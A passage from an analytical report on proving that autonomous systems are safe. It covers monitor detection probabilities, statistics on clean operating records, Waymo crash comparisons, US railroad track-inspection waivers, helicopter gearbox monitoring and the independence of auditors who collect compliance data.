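Organisers can reduce the problem by using recordings of real near misses and letting an outsider choose them. They can also test each condition separately. Twenty-nine detections at noon do not support a claim about dusk, so a 90% claim for noon, dusk and heavy rain would take 87 trials, 29 in each condition.

### Is the monitor still working?

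A monitor that passed its trial in March may have a dead sensor by June, and its record will then be as clean as if the ferry had run perfectly. Self-tests can reveal sensor faults. A lidar can measure the distance to a fixed point on the ferry's own bow, and a change in the measured distance shows that the sensor has drifted. A counter that goes up with every new reading exposes a frozen sensor, which would pass a simple check that its readings are within range.

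The detection probability also depends on how often the crew or software runs these tests. If a monitor fails silently at a rate of λ per hour and someone tests it every T hours, each failure goes unnoticed for about T/2 hours on average, so the monitor is not working for roughly λT/2 of the time. With one silent failure per 20,000 operating hours and one test a year, or every 5,000 operating hours, that is about 12%. A monitor that detects 99% of canoes when it works would then detect only about 87% overall. Daily tests would cut the time it is not working to about 0.03%. But a self-test covers only the parts it exercises, so measuring the distance to the bow does not show that the software can recognise a kayak.

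In aviation, engineers may rely on a program's results without checking them by hand only if the program has gone through tool qualification. The industry's guidance, DO-330, sets five levels of qualification, the strictest of which is for tools that could insert an error into the most critical aircraft software. A tool that can only miss errors normally falls under the lowest level, TQL-5, where its user writes down what the tool must do in its intended setting and shows that it does. If the tool's results are used to justify skipping other checks, it may fall under the stricter TQL-4, where its developer must also document and verify the tool's requirements.

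Qualification establishes whether one version of a tool is acceptable in one setting, but it doesn't give a detection probability. That suits a tool with an exact task, such as recording which lines of code a test has run. A canoe detector will always miss some canoes, so an assessor would also need blind trials to estimate how often it does.

### Scoring the monitor in service

The ferry's own logs can show how the monitor performs on its real route if someone can tell when it was wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to judge this for a monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. Each log entry contains the software version, the conditions and the data the monitor received. Analysts then decide what the monitor should have done, using a rule they fixed in advance that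 does not use the monitor's own score.

If the monitor allowed a manoeuvre, later data usually show whether that was right. An intervention is harder to judge, because a ferry that stops and hits nothing may not have needed to stop. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. Salako and Muhammad accept that such reconstructions depend on the simulation and may not be conclusive.

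In an invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. Its overall error rate is very low, but its detection probability depends on how often an intervention was necessary. If that was only ten times, the monitor missed one danger in five.

A monitor's log can mislead if it does not separate misses from false alarms. In a hypothetical case, a cautious assessor is 95% confident in a monitor when it makes its first error. If the assessor doesn't know which kind of error it was, enough further correct decisions will restore the lost confidence. An assessor who starts with the same beliefs but knows the kind of error will never fully regain it, however many correct decisions follow. Those beliefs allow that a good monitor might almost never make that kind of error, so the error is strong evidence of a bad monitor. The less informed assessor ends up more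 confident, which is the more dangerous way to be wrong. Full recovery becomes possible if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error, but that takes evidence about each kind.

### What a clean record shows

If the ferry fails dangerously at a rate of r per hour, the chance of n hours without a failure is about e^(−rn). This drops to 5% when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n clean hours, an assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that:

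r ≤ 3/n

A 10,000-hour record supports an upper limit of one dangerous failure per 3,333 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the record does not show that it is.

This assumes that the monitor catches everything. If it detects a fraction d of the failures, it records them at a rate of only dr. The limit then applies to dr, which gives:

r ≤ 3/(dn)

With a detection probability of 90%, the limit for the ferry weakens to one failure per 3,000 hours, and with 50% to one per 1,667. The detection probability also has to be right for the kinds of failure this ferry has. If it comes from a trial with 95% confidence, the assessor can be only 90% confident of the combined result, because either the detection probability or the limit might be wrong.

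Claims of low failure rates take a very long time to support. Even with a perfect monitor, a claim of at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour would need 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 ferries that each run 5,000 hours a year would take 60 years to accumulate those hours.

### Counting deaths on the road

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the best-known calculation of this kind in 2016. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death:

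3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about twelve and a half years to cover 274 million miles. The driverless taxi company Waymo had covered just over 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

The number of miles driven is no longer the obstacle. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from the 220 million that Waymo (2026) reported for the end of March. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July. In October, the head of its parent company said Waymo had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a Chinese news item.

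However, 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. Waymo's published comparison combines fatal and serious-injury crashes, and its percentages imply about three such crashes, so it does not show that nobody died. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and three to about 711 million.

The national death rate is also a rough benchmark, since it includes country roads and freeways. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides a closer one. From 2021 to 2024, in the areas where Waymo operated, human drivers covered 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways and had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles there without a fatal crash. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without one, so those miles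 are weak evidence about deaths.

Other companies are much further behind. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. Even if every mile had been driverless and free of deaths, the record would only show that the death rate was below about 27 times the 2013 figure.

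### Waymo's crashes and claims

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a fleet needs fewer miles to show a difference in injury rates. In Waymo's comparison, which covers driving through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo did the analysis itself, using its own mileage figures and the crash reports that operators must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human figures come from state police records.

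Police records are a fairly poor monitor of human driving. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the detection probability is 68%. Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. To address the same mismatch, they read the federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three had to agree, or all three settled the case by discussion. They found 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%.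 The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers.

For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an overall reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure, but the two used very different benchmarks. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of this gap. Most of the rest probably arises because Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Both choices are defensible, and Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers under either, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the benchmark.

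Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Of the 64 Waymo cars in those crashes, 31 had no occupants who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crash reports from all operators and estimated that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes.

Jang's study also shows how a company's wording can influence an outside analyst. A language model classified the crashes from the operators' written descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only seven of these from the descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to determine which vehicle struck the other. Of the crashes that caused an injury, 7.5% had descriptions that omitted it.

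Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that involved the reinsurance company Swiss Re. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

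| Analysis | Source of the driverless data | Source of the human data | Who analysed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Waymo's mileage and crash reports, with police reports for serious injuries | State police and mileage records | Waymo |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Waymo's mileage and operators' crash reports | State police and federal mileage records | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety |
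| Swiss Re claims study, 25.3 million miles | Waymo's mileage and claims | Swiss Re's claims data | Swiss Re and Waymo staff |
| Jang, crash types without mileage | Crash reports from all operators | National sample of police-reported crashes | Jang |

Teoh and colleagues independently assessed evidence that Waymo and other operators generated. They could compare only Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers because other companies publish little or no mileage data. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an American insurers' association still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently.

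### What near misses add

Near misses are more common than injuries, so they provide information sooner. Suppose there has been one collision for every 1,000 near misses, and the ferry has ten near misses in 10,000 hours. That implies one collision per million hours. Supporting that rate directly would take three million hours without a collision. Safety performance indicators often rely on this reasoning.

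The reasoning depends on the ratio of near misses to collisions staying the same. The ratio changed in the simulated car that Terrosi and colleagues tested. Dangerous situations became rarer between two stages of training, but crashes did not. An assessor who watched only the dangerous situations would have concluded that the car had become much safer.

Zhao and colleagues reject a similar shortcut based on disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a test vehicle. They consider the trend useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. A company could lower the number by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. A rise in near misses or disengagements is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a fall is much weaker evidence of safety.

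### Counting what assessors already know

The 3/n rule leaves out everything engineers knew before the first mile. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify so much detail. Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90% sure that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Of all the sets of probabilities that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

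For a clean record, the least favourable beliefs involve just two possibilities. Either the car barely meets its goal of ε deaths per mile, or it is very slightly worse than the human rate, p. A much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone already, so it would be easier to rule out. The assessor begins with odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets its goal and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% sure. Clean miles raise the odds gradually, and the number required is:

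n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million miles. To claim a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, a classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while conservative Bayesian inference requires 79 billion even if the assessor starts 90% sure. No amount of clean driving can support a claim stronger than the original goal.

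*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests the method could make the necessary testing feasible for a car that people already have high confidence in. But most of the reduction in testing comes from that initial confidence, and people will disagree about it. Zhao and colleagues would base it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be sound. If the ferry's maker chose the 90%, the conclusion would depend largely on the maker's own judgment, so an outside assessor should set the figure or at least challenge it.

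### After an update or a move

All these calculations treat the failure rate as constant, but a software update can change it. If a fleet of 100 ferries receives new software every week, each version runs for a total of about 9,600 hours. Without counting earlier versions' records, a week with no dangerous failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only one per 3,200 hours.

Throwing away the old record would be wasteful if the new version is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much it is worth when a car with 69 million clean miles receives an update or moves to another city:

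| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is more than the 69 million miles the original car needed because the original assessment started with 90% confidence that the car met a very strict goal, whereas the new one starts only with the weaker belief that the car is no worse than before. A longer record for the old version can even weaken the case for the new version, because it fits well with the old version being almost perfect and the new one not, a possibility the 20% doubt allows for.

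Old evidence can lose most of its value even when conditions improve. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In their calculation, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. They have not yet extended this calculation to software updates.

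The monitor also needs new blind trials after an update, and these should count false alarms as well as misses. When there were twice as many vehicles on the road, the monitor that Terrosi and colleagues studied gave false alarms twice as often with the last version of the driving software as with the first. Leahy and colleagues would like autonomous systems to assess how far a change has weakened their own verification and to warn their users, but they point out that someone would have to verify that assessment too.

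Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes did not measure how its cars would handle roadworks at freeway speed, because the human benchmark behind that figure leaves out freeways. In November 2026, California ordered the company to stop driving on the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the stoppage followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

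## What has happened where sensors took over inspections?

Waymo's cars never had twice-weekly walk-round inspections, so their record cannot show what happens when such inspections stop. Longer experience of that comes from railways, helicopters and ships. Nearly all of it involves conventional equipment, where metal wears, cracks or shifts and people remain in charge. Some of these precedents apply better than others to a driverless ferry.

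### How good were the inspectors?

A monitor that replaces an inspector has to match what the inspector achieved, which may be less than people assume. American states have inspected their highway bridges under national standards since 1971, mostly by eye. The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) was the first thorough study of how reliable these inspections were. Forty-nine inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania, all with the same tools, while observers recorded how they worked.

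In a routine bridge inspection, the inspector rates the deck, the structure that carries it and the supports underneath, each from 0 to 9. On average, inspectors gave each part four or five different ratings. The researchers predicted from these results that 95% of ratings would lie within two points of the average, so two qualified inspectors could differ by four points on the same bridge.

States order in-depth inspections to find specific defects such as cracked welds. The Federal Highway Administration reported that only 3.9% of the weld inspections it studied correctly identified cracks. If ten inspectors with that success rate independently examined one cracked weld, there would be about a 33% chance that at least one would report the crack. The chance would be lower if the crack was hard for everyone to see. On another task, 22 teams estimated how much of a concrete deck had begun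 to separate into layers, and six came within five percentage points of the figure the agency's engineers measured.

The results varied with the inspectors' eyesight, their fear of traffic, how rushed they felt and whether they used a flashlight. Inspectors who noted small details on one bridge tended to do so on the next, while others consistently noticed large deformations. The defects a state learned about therefore depended partly on which inspector it sent.

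These figures do not apply to every kind of inspection, since a crack in a weld is far harder to see than a missing bolt. The inspectors also knew observers were watching them, which may have made them more careful than usual. But the trial is a good reason to measure how well human inspectors perform before declaring a sensor inferior, and railways have rarely done that as carefully as in this trial.

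### From test programmes to a court order

Federal rules require railroads to inspect most busy main-line track by eye twice a week. Inspectors walk beside the track or drive along it in a truck fitted with rail wheels. They look for loose fasteners, rotten crossties, cracked joints, blocked drains and anything else that might derail a train.

Track geometry measurement systems do part of a track inspector's work with sensors. As a vehicle travels along the track, they measure the distance between the rails, how far the rails bend sideways or dip, and whether one sits higher than the other. Some systems need no crew and ride in an ordinary-looking boxcar or on a locomotive. Railroads may use these systems as often as they like, but they need permission to send out inspectors less often.

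That exchange dates back to at least 1974. Since then, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), the US railway safety regulator, the Long Island Rail Road has had a waiver under which it inspects by eye once a week and runs a staffed geometry car every quarter. In 2018 the agency approved programmes at each of the largest freight railroads to test crewless measurement alongside different schedules of visual inspection. The track workers' union challenged the programme at BNSF, one of those railroads, but the D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge.

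The tests were less informative than they could have been because several of the railroads never cut their visual inspections below the legal minimum. Those railroads could show that the sensors found defects, but not that the track stayed safe with fewer visual inspections.

BNSF cut its inspections, and in January 2021 the agency gave it a waiver to continue doing so on more routes. When BNSF asked to expand the waiver again, the agency refused. A federal appeals court found the refusal badly explained and sent the decision back to the agency in March 2023. The agency refused again that June, arguing among other things that sensors cannot directly detect problems with drainage, vegetation, crossties, joints or switches.

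In June 2024 the same court ordered the expansion. In *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2024) agreed with the agency that the choice was between sensors with full visual inspections and sensors with fewer inspections, because BNSF could use its sensors anyway. But the agency had demanded proof that the waiver would improve safety, while the law requires only that a waiver be "consistent with railroad safety". The agency had also dismissed the same worries about drainage and crossties in 2021 and did not explain why it had changed its mind. Although the court had earlier written that BNSF's programme "appears to have been an unqualified success", it based its order on faults in the agency's reasoning and did not reassess the engineering evidence.

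Meanwhile, a working group of the agency's advisory committee had been trying since 2019 to agree on a general rule. It met 11 times. In October 2023 the agency told the group that the test programmes had shown potential safety benefits from crewless measurement, but that a fuller assessment would need wider use and a closer look at how railroads responded to the data. The group could not reach consensus, and its task closed in March 2024. This also weakened the agency's position in court, where it had mainly argued that everyone should wait for the group.

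### What the railroads asked for and what they got

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked for a national waiver. In *TGMS Waiver Petition*, its lawyer, Gordon (2025), reported that track in the test programmes and waivers had 3.08 geometry defects per 100 miles before they began and 0.24 over the life of the programmes. Gordon attributed the fall to frequent measurement, which lets a railroad see a dip growing and repair it before it exceeds a limit. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports a 63% reduction on BNSF's main line between Los Angeles and Chicago.

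This is good evidence that frequent measurement improves track geometry. However, the track in the programmes started out better than the industry average of 5.91 defects per 100 miles. The figure also leaves out crossties, joints and drains, the parts that fewer visual inspections would put at risk.

On 5 December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration granted part of the request, for five years. It counts a geometry defect wherever the track no longer meets the standard for its speed class and trains would have to slow to the limit of a lower class. The defect is serious if trains would have to drop two or more classes.

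| | Railroads' request | Waiver granted |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry runs | Once a month | Once a month |
| Geometry defects allowed per 100 miles tested | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Serious defects allowed per 100 miles tested | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours, or 48 if serious | 24 hours, or at once if serious |
| Return to full visual inspections | After two months over the limit | The next inspection week |

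Railroads must also check every geometry defect in the field and report any derailment on the waiver routes within 24 hours. Each month they must submit the defects found by both methods, the runs they missed and the causes of derailments. The agency is to publish these reports with its own analysis. After the first year, the agency will consider whether inspectors could come even less often.

The railroad trains and qualifies its own staff to validate the data. They review each reading that exceeds a limit and may dismiss it as erroneous before anyone visits the track. The 24 hours start only when the review is finished. The agency requires the review to be prompt but sets no deadline for it. The agency may run its own geometry cars over the same track and compare the results, and it may suspend the waiver if its inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railroad's.

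Slow trains may legally use rougher track. The agency foresaw that a railroad could therefore record few defects by imposing a low speed limit just before a geometry run, then lift the limit afterwards without repairing anything, and the waiver forbids this.

Railroads may propose how to group their routes when they calculate defect rates, so a group could pass even if one of its routes has many defects. According to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), a notice from the track workers' union, the railroad CSX put 40 subdivisions with 4,516 miles of track into a single group. If CSX tested every mile once in a month, the group could have 90 geometry defects and still pass. All 90 could be on one subdivision of average length, which would then have about 80 defects per 100 miles.

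A larger weakness is that the trigger for bringing inspectors back counts only defects in track geometry. If crossties began to rot under well-aligned rails, the defect rates would stay low until the rails moved, and inspectors who might have noticed the rot would still be coming half as often. The monthly reports also list defects that inspectors find by eye, but a rise in those does not automatically restore the old schedule.

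### The first monthly reports

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, BNSF followed in the south of its network on 5 April, and CSX on 1 July. BMWED calculates that the waiver would cover nearly a third of the largest railroads' track by July.

The union's main argument is that sensors can detect only 26% of track defects. It bases this on its claim that 74% of the defects human inspectors identify are of kinds the sensors are not designed to detect. But the 74% figure leaves out defects that inspectors overlook, so it cannot show what share of all defects sensors could find. The union also wants railroads to use the sensors more, alongside two visual inspections a week.

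Before starting, each railroad had to file its recent inspection records. These are the union's counts from those filings:

| Railroad | Geometry defects found by inspectors | Geometry defects found by sensors | All defects found by inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 156 | 719 | 7,142 |
| Union Pacific | 16 | 35 | 645 |
| CSX | 0 | 60 | 252 |

BMWED presents these numbers as a victory for inspectors, who found many times more defects in total. But the sensors found more geometry defects on all three railroads, and at CSX they covered less than half as many miles as the inspectors. The railroads have long cited a finding from BNSF's programme that automated inspection identified 200 defects for every one found by eye. That ratio can only make sense for geometry defects and is far too high for track defects as a whole.

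Inspectors did better on an important measure, the number of serious geometry defects found. At BNSF they found at least 42, while the sensors found 10. Perhaps these defects grew quickly, and an inspector who came twice a week reached them before the next geometry run. Whichever method finds a defect first gets credit for it, so none of these counts measures either method's probability of detection. Measuring that would require using both methods on the same track on the same day and keeping each method's results from the people using the other.

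Inspectors who went to check CSX's sensor findings could not confirm 33% of them. Some were presumably false alarms. Others may have been real defects that inspectors missed, because a heavy vehicle can push a weak spot out of shape and the rails may spring back after it passes.

The union's totals for the first month under the waiver are inconsistent. BMWED's letter of 10 June, *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), reports that inspectors found about 3,573 defects and sensors found 454, a ratio of 7.9 to 1. The figures for BNSF and Union Pacific on the union's web page add up to 3,170 and 247, a ratio of nearly 13 to 1. On either count, inspectors still found most of the defects after their visits were halved, as expected when the sensors measure only geometry.

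BMWED's other complaints are harder to dismiss. BNSF reported more than 1,000 miles that it had not tested that month, and Union Pacific more than 100. Three of Union Pacific's ten groups of routes exceeded the limit for serious defects. On both railroads, inspectors found defects on track that the sensors had already run over. These defects may have appeared after the run, or the sensors may have missed them or been unable to measure them. BMWED objects that both railroads filed only summaries and lists of exceptions, not the underlying geometry measurements, so an outsider could not tell which of these had happened.

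Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reports that by September the railroad's sensors had found more than 200 geometry defects on the waiver routes, five times as many as visual inspections had. It adds that 96% of the defects inspectors found there needed only routine maintenance. This is a fair reply to the union's totals, which count a worn fastener and a badly shifted rail as one defect each. But the other 4% needed more than routine maintenance, and Union Pacific accepts that visual inspections play "a critical role" in finding what geometry sensors cannot.

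The division of labour between sensors and inspectors may change. Jefferies (2026), who heads the railroads' association, told a Senate subcommittee that Union Pacific also scans track with cameras and lasers mounted on trucks, and covered 644,000 miles this way in 2025. AI software then searches the measurements for changes. If such systems can recognise a cracked joint or a missing fastener, the union's 26% figure will be out of date. However, the waiver does not require these systems, and its defect limits do not account for what they find.

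### Joplin

On 25 September 2021, an Amtrak passenger train derailed on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, killing three people and injuring 49. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, attributed the derailment to a combination of worn rail, a joint that sank under load, unstable ground and misaligned track.

The misalignment grew within hours. The NTSB examined video from the last three trains to cross the curve before the accident. At 12:37 p.m. a passenger train swayed markedly as it passed over rail that had already shifted. Freight trains did the same at 1:31 and 1:42. The Amtrak train reached the curve a little over two hours later. Its camera recorded the rails moving about 2.9 inches sideways one second before the derailment.

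Both sides of the waiver dispute can cite this accident. House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats (2025), who opposed the railroads' request, quoted the investigators' conclusion that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". But human inspection had also failed. The Spokesman-Review's *NTSB blames poor track conditions for fatal 2021 Amtrak derailment* (2023) reports that the board concluded the inspector's workload had probably kept him from walking the track in time.

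The investigators also found that an existing type of sensor, mounted on an ordinary locomotive to record how the vehicle moves over the track, could have identified the deterioration that day. They recommended fitting it to every locomotive at the major freight railroads. The Independent's *Montana train derailment report renews calls for automated systems* cautions that equipping tens of thousands of locomotives might cost too much, and that it is not entirely clear the sensor would have caught this combination of flaws.

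A monthly geometry run or a twice-weekly inspection is unlikely to catch a fault that becomes dangerous in one afternoon. A sensor on every train would have had several chances to detect it, but someone would still have had to act on the reading. According to FreightWaves' *NTSB*, the board asked for certain alerts to automatically trigger an order for trains to slow down. The accident is therefore stronger evidence for continuous monitoring than for the monthly runs in the waiver, and it does not support sending inspectors less often.

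### Derailments since the waiver

Union Pacific reports no derailments caused by track on its waiver routes from March to early September 2026. BMWED counted three derailments there in just over the first month but did not give their causes, so both statements may be true.

There were no track-caused derailments on those routes in 163 days, but that is a short period. By the 3/n rule for clean records, the true rate could still be as high as about seven a year, at 95% confidence. Union Pacific also inspects more often than the waiver requires. Its inspection coverage rose from about 17,000 track miles in March to 29,000 in June, including extra visits to places that the sensors had flagged. The extra inspections may be excellent practice, but they mean that the record is little evidence of what would happen if the railroad inspected only as often as the waiver requires.

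Norfolk Southern trains derailed four times at Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026. Two of the derailments, on 11 August and 23 October, came after the waiver took effect there on 2 August. But Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the company said it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the sensors only as a supplement. If so, the number of derailments at Altoona is not evidence for or against the waiver.

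The Federal Railroad Administration requires each railroad to report how far it has actually reduced its inspections, and will not accept data from a railroad that has made no reduction as evidence that reductions are safe. But the agency has not dealt with another source of bias, which is that railroads choose the routes. If they enter their best-kept lines, those lines will probably have fewer derailments than the rest of the network however often they are inspected. A stronger test would randomly choose which eligible routes kept two inspections a week.

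### Gearboxes that failed without a warning

Offshore helicopters have carried vibration monitors since the 1990s. Sensors on the gearbox casing record its vibration. Software then isolates the signal of each gear or shaft by averaging the recording over many of that part's rotations, which largely cancels out vibration from other parts. A chipped tooth or a cracked shaft changes that signal. Engineers download the results between flights and investigate any that cross a threshold or climb steadily. The monitors mostly supplement manual checks rather than replace them.

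Sensors can reveal damage that nobody could see without taking the gearbox apart, but they are much less sensitive to some parts than to others. In the last stage of a large helicopter's gearbox, for example, several planet gears circle a central gear. Each planet gear moves towards and away from the fixed sensors as it circles, and its signal mixes with those of its neighbours.

On 1 April 2009, a planet gear broke up in the gearbox of a Super Puma off the coast of Scotland. The main rotor separated and all 16 people aboard died. British investigators found that the vibration data had contained no warning of the failure. A week earlier, a separate monitor, a magnetic plug in the gearbox, had caught a metal particle. The people who dealt with it did not recognise it as a sign that the gear was breaking up, and the helicopter flew another 36 hours before the accident.

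On 29 April 2016, a planet gear failed again in a later model of the same helicopter family, killing 13 people near Turøy in Norway. This time the crack spread beneath the surface and shed very little metal. Norwegian investigators concluded that the maintenance procedures and onboard monitoring systems were unlikely to have detected it. The helicopter's vibration monitor and particle detector both missed the crack, even though they work on different physical principles.

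The monitors did register another kind of damage. In 2012 two helicopters came down in the North Sea after a gearbox shaft cracked through in each, and everyone survived. Vibration readings for the shaft had been rising before each accident, but both helicopters had stayed in service.

Vibration monitoring worked on the shaft but not on the planet gears. An assessor who knew only that it "works on gearboxes" would have wrongly expected it to detect a failing planet gear. Thousands of flights without an alarm would not have corrected this mistake, because the monitoring raised no alarm whether the planet gears were sound or about to fail.

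### Surveyors ashore

The change has been less drastic on ships, where most digital surveys keep the same tests and change only where the surveyor works. DNV, then called DNV GL, ran an early pilot with the equipment maker Kongsberg and the offshore contractor Subsea 7. It approved a digital version of the annual dynamic positioning trial in 2022. In the digital version, the crew still stops a thruster or cuts the power, but the surveyor judges the response from a recording.

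Tests that deliberately cause a fault, as fault injection does, provide stronger evidence than a geometry car or a vibration sensor. For example, a backup generator that will not start looks healthy until someone tests it.

The surveyor depends on the log, though, and Kongsberg makes dynamic positioning systems as well as the program that records the trials. If a ship uses both, an error in how Kongsberg's products label a signal could affect both the control system and the record of its test. A surveyor on deck could have compared the screen with the sea and the ship's movement.

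Surveys by video link have a similar limit. A crew member carries the camera while the surveyor ashore asks to see a valve or a stretch of deck. This saves a journey and works well for confirming a repair they both know about, but less well for discovering something new. The surveyor sees only what the camera shows, and the person holding it works for the owner.

The railway filings allow at least a rough comparison of what people and sensors find. DNV could make a similar comparison for ships by having one surveyor aboard and another ashore judge the same trial separately, then comparing their lists of defects. It could do this on ships whose owners already pay for an ordinary survey.

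### What carries over to autonomous systems

In these cases, sensors did best when they repeatedly measured a quantity with a known limit, such as the distance between two rails. They detected small deviations that inspectors overlooked and trends that no single visit would reveal. They were poor at detecting damage that barely affected their measurements, including damage to the planet gears, and could not detect problems they weren't designed to detect, such as a blocked drain.

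Much of this applies directly to the driverless ferry's machinery. Its thrusters, bearings and hull wear like those of any ship, and sensors could probably take over some of the surveyor's measurements. A year's log of its distances from other craft would resemble a geometry record and be useful for the same reasons.

The regulator could let railroads halve their visual inspections partly because the remaining ones still covered what the sensors could not measure. Visual inspections could not do the same for the ferry's recognition software, because a visiting surveyor can tell little about software by looking. Whatever the monitor missed would stay hidden unless something else revealed it, such as blind trials with real canoes or reports from the kayakers.

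Track also changes more slowly than software, although Joplin was an exception. Measuring it monthly makes sense because most dips in the rails take weeks to grow, and last month's measurement is a good guide to this month's. With weekly software updates, the ferry's monitor would have to run continuously and report on each version separately.

Even so, the form of the railway waiver is worth copying. The regulator allowed a smaller reduction than the industry wanted, set numerical limits, required the results to be published and kept the power to take its own measurements. The ferry could have a similar arrangement, but it would need a different response when a limit is broken. A railroad that breaks a limit goes back to inspecting twice a week. Sending more surveyors to inspect a neural network would achieve little, so the ferry would have to go back to the last approved version of its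 software or to having a captain aboard.

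## Does it matter who controls the monitor and its data?

A waiver with numerical limits works only if whoever collects the numbers reports them honestly. American railroads validate their own sensor readings. A ferry maker that ran its own monitor would have the same control over its data, and a reason to abuse it, because the ferry could lose its certificate after a bad month. Economists have measured how much such interests distort evidence by comparing official pollution readings with independent ones.

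### Auditors whom the factories paid

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, samples air and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution board. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit one plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

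Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly chose about half of these to follow new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
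- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
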